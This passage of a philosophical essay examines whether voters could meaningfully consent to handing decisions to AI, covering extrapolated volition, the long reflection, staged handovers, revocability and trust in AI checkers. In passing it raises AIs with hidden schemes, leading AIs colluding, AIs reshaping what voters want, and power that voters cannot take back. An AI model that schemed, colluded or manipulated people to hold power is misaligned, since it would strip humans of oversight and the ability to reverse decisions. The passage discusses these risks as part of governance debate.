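Hypothetical consent does seem enough to justify a brief interruption. In another of Enoch's examples, a stranger is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and it will take time to find an interpreter who can warn her. Holding her back seems permissible because she would agree to it if she knew about the danger. An AI that foresaw a disaster might likewise be justified in delaying a vote long enough to explain the danger. But once the interpreter has warned the stranger, the original justification for holding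 her back no longer applies.

### Whether an informed self still speaks for the original

Even a perfect prediction would be useless if there were no definite answer to predict. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood every life open to her. This account works well for Fred and the diamond, but *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (David Sobel, 1994) argues that it is unworkable.

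However, she might need to know what each life is like to live. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the blogger gwern, describes two ways she could find out. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But if she remembers being a film star, she cannot experience life in a remote village the way someone who has never left it does. Or she might forget each life before starting the next. She would then judge each one freshly, but her verdicts might contradict one another, and it is unclear which should count.

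Even if a voter got all her memories back at the end, the order in which she had lived in the societies could still affect her preference. If she lived first in a society run by humans and then in one full of digital minds, she might prefer the second mainly because she had just grown used to it. In the opposite order, she might prefer the human-run one. Evidence could not show which order was correct.

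Connie Rosati raised two further problems in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. First, a person may not care what her informed self wants. An ideal adviser would need empathy to understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, but if the woman has none, she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants it.

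The other problem is that the adviser might have no character of her own. A life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" develop different sensibilities, and only a certain sort of person can appreciate each. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to change her character so readily that it is hard to see how she could prefer one. Pettigrew's weights for present and future selves raise the same problem.

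There are good replies to both critics, but they mostly work by requiring less of the adviser. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible, and notes that the objections do not affect accounts that require only the available information and freedom from emotional distress. *Against utilitarianism* argues that the objections assume a judge who never makes mistakes, and that a fallible judge could manage without complete information. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her, so her informed self need not ignore them. These replies make it reasonable to ask what a calm and well-briefed voter would want, but they give much less support to predictions about what a mind would want after living through a thousand possible futures.

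Shemmer (2011) sets a stricter limit in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. He argues that an informed self could reasonably want someone to have a desire only if it could reliably convey to that person the information behind the desire. This limit is attractive, but it leaves little need for the informed self's judgment in a vote, because advisers who can convey the reasons for a settlement to voters can also ask them whether they accept it.

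The post *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* tries to deal directly with the influence of order. It considers all the possible life stories of one person and sets aside those in which somebody rewrites her mind or swindles her. Her decisions across the remaining stories, taken together, would count as her own view. A superintelligence could not do the thinking for her, because with too much help the decisions would no longer be hers. Someone would still have to say which stories were legitimate and how to combine them. The post would mostly leave this to the person herself, but she might answer differently in different stories.

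### Agreeing to a procedure

Voters could avoid many of these problems by deciding how later decisions will be made, rather than approving each one. Surgical patients already do this. A patient with unexplained abdominal pain may agree to an exploratory operation without knowing what the surgeon will find or approving each cut. She knows who will operate, what the operation is for and what the main risks are, and she can rule out particular procedures. The surgeon may change the plan within those limits, but may not also replace a worn hip.

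Voters would similarly need to understand:

- which decisions they are handing over, and which they are keeping;
- who or what will decide, and how good the evidence is that it can be trusted;
- what it is supposed to achieve, and that it may produce results they dislike;
- what it must never do;
- who can stop it, how, and until when;
- what will happen if they do.

Most adults could learn this much, and open-ended questions could test whether they had. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs compromise autonomy, which implies that autonomy requires less than this. He may be right that an ignorant choice can still be a person's own. But informed consent should also help people protect their interests, and a voter who did not know that she could never withdraw would miss an important chance to protect hers.

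The proposals differ in what voters would be authorising and how long they could change their minds.

| Proposal | What voters would authorise | When they could revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI that acts on their predicted wishes | Before it starts; later only if their predicted wishes allow it |
| Long reflection | A delay, and someone to enforce it | Throughout, if the enforcers still answer to them |
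| Handover | AIs that decide within agreed limits | During testing; later only if the AIs honour a right to take power back |

A surgical patient can withdraw until the anaesthetic takes effect. After that she depends on the staff, but she will probably wake up within hours and can complain. Voters who hand power to AIs might never get it back. Bentham's Bulldog suggests making an early handover reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, but also recognises that AIs would eventually have to control the legal system. A right to take power back is worth little if people have to enforce it in courts run by the AIs they want to remove. If digital minds had gained the vote and outnumbered humans by then, humans could not win a vote to revoke the handover either.

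Dividing the permission into stages would therefore be safer. Voters could let AIs advise for some years, then let them make decisions that people can reverse, and hold a separate vote before allowing anything permanent. They could also make the permission expire unless they renewed it, so that people who wanted to stop would not have to campaign against a very persuasive AI.

Surgeons also have a fixed aim. A patient and her surgeon broadly agree on what counts as getting better, and she can tell afterwards whether the pain has gone. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs whose values change as they reflect, so their aims could change after people had consented. People could consent to that, but they would be giving a much wider permission than any surgical patient does.

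### Who checks the procedure

Voters may also need advice to judge a procedure. To decide whether an AI was free of hidden schemes, they would rely on experts, who might rely on another AI to inspect it. Voters would then need a reason to trust the second AI, and so on.

This problem is acute in the handover proposal. To tell whether an AI has discovered objective values or just likes its own conclusions, Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking it, once people have enough assurance that it is good at philosophy. But if philosophers provide that assurance, they will be assessing a mind that is supposed to surpass them, on questions where they disagree with one another. As a further safeguard, the essay suggests acting only when leading AIs from different companies agree, with investigators checking that they have not colluded. This would make it harder for one company to seize power, though AIs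 with similar training might still share a mistake.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers must choose how the first extrapolation works, and that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Voters could appoint a body to choose the method, but they would then have to judge that body.

Patients face the same regress all the time. A woman trusts a surgeon because her family doctor recommended him and a board licensed him, but she cannot assess the board. The chain of trust is reasonable because it ends with ordinary people seeing that most patients who have the operation get better.

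Voters need a similar stopping point. Goldstein and Salib find one in the theory that democracy works mainly by correcting errors. Under this theory, voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, without identifying the best policy in advance. A voter who could not follow an AI's moral philosophy could still notice that her benefits had stopped or that the courts had become slower. A procedure could therefore earn trust where its results are quick and visible.

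That would justify a limited and reversible permission. It would do much less to justify a permanent one, because voters would not see some harms in time. They might not notice that digital minds were suffering, or that their own influence was shrinking while their incomes rose. If the AI also changed what they wanted, they might no longer count the result as a harm.

### The case for ordinary institutions

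Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone needs a new procedure. They recommend markets governed by democratic institutions, even for a future with superintelligence and space colonies. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrialisation but did not foresee that liberal societies would respond with welfare states and higher wages.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about markets raises a difficulty for extrapolated volition. Economists have long argued that people cannot put into words much of what they know about their own wants, and reveal it only when they choose between actual goods at actual prices. On a stronger version of this view, which Goldstein and Salib take from Friedrich Hayek, the information may not exist until people choose. An AI predicting what a voter would want might then be looking for a preference she had not yet formed. This is a reason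 to let her choose, but it does not make extrapolation impossible, because a very good model of her mind might still predict how she would form the preference.

They also think a long reflection would be less liberal than it sounds. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. People could spend two centuries preparing for such a change only if somebody prevented it in the meantime, perhaps by banning advanced AI or space settlement. If the reflection just means continued debate in a free society, it has already been going on for centuries.

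Goldstein and Salib see two options if an AI does the reflecting. A government could force people to obey the AI's conclusions, or the AI could argue for them in public like everyone else. They prefer public argument, but suspect that an AI with very unusual ideals would struggle to persuade anyone. That may underestimate the AI, since current models persuade people well in experiments. If voters believed whatever the most capable AI told them, elections would keep them formally sovereign, but that sovereignty would lose most of its value.

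Elections let people make actual decisions repeatedly and learn from the results, so they respect people's sovereignty better than hypothetical consent does. However, they do not ensure informed consent, because nobody tests what voters understand and nobody votes on the combined effect of millions of purchases. A liberal society could end up in a future that its citizens would have rejected if anyone had described it to them.

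Defenders of the other proposals had published some answers before *Liberalism Forever* appeared. *For A Deep Reflection* avoids most of the objection about growth, because AI could shorten the reflection to a few years. It also points out that if people had settled other planets a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Bentham's Bulldog argues that ordinary politics may be too slow for very rapid change, and that a handover could happen by liberal means. If digital minds gained economic and political rights, they would eventually make nearly all the decisions because there would be so many of them.

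Goldstein and Salib also support legal rights for AIs that have goals of their own, but not one vote for each AI, because anyone who could afford enough computing power could then win an election by creating voters who shared his opinions. They suggest capping the AIs' share of the vote, limiting how fast AIs can reproduce, or denying the vote to AIs that only carry out their owners' wishes. They would put many of these rules in a constitution, where an ordinary majority could not remove them. Such rules would leave humans more power to revoke an agreement, but digital minds with interests of their own could reasonably complain that they had less than an equal say.

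The disagreement is largely about whether there will be time to correct mistakes. Goldstein and Salib note that the best-known argument for permanent lock-in assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They think elections, individual rights and the separation of powers would help prevent one from forming. If so, voters can accept a good deal of ignorance, because they will have other chances to decide. But if AI gave one company or government that kind of power between two elections, voters might discover the mistake and be unable to reverse it.
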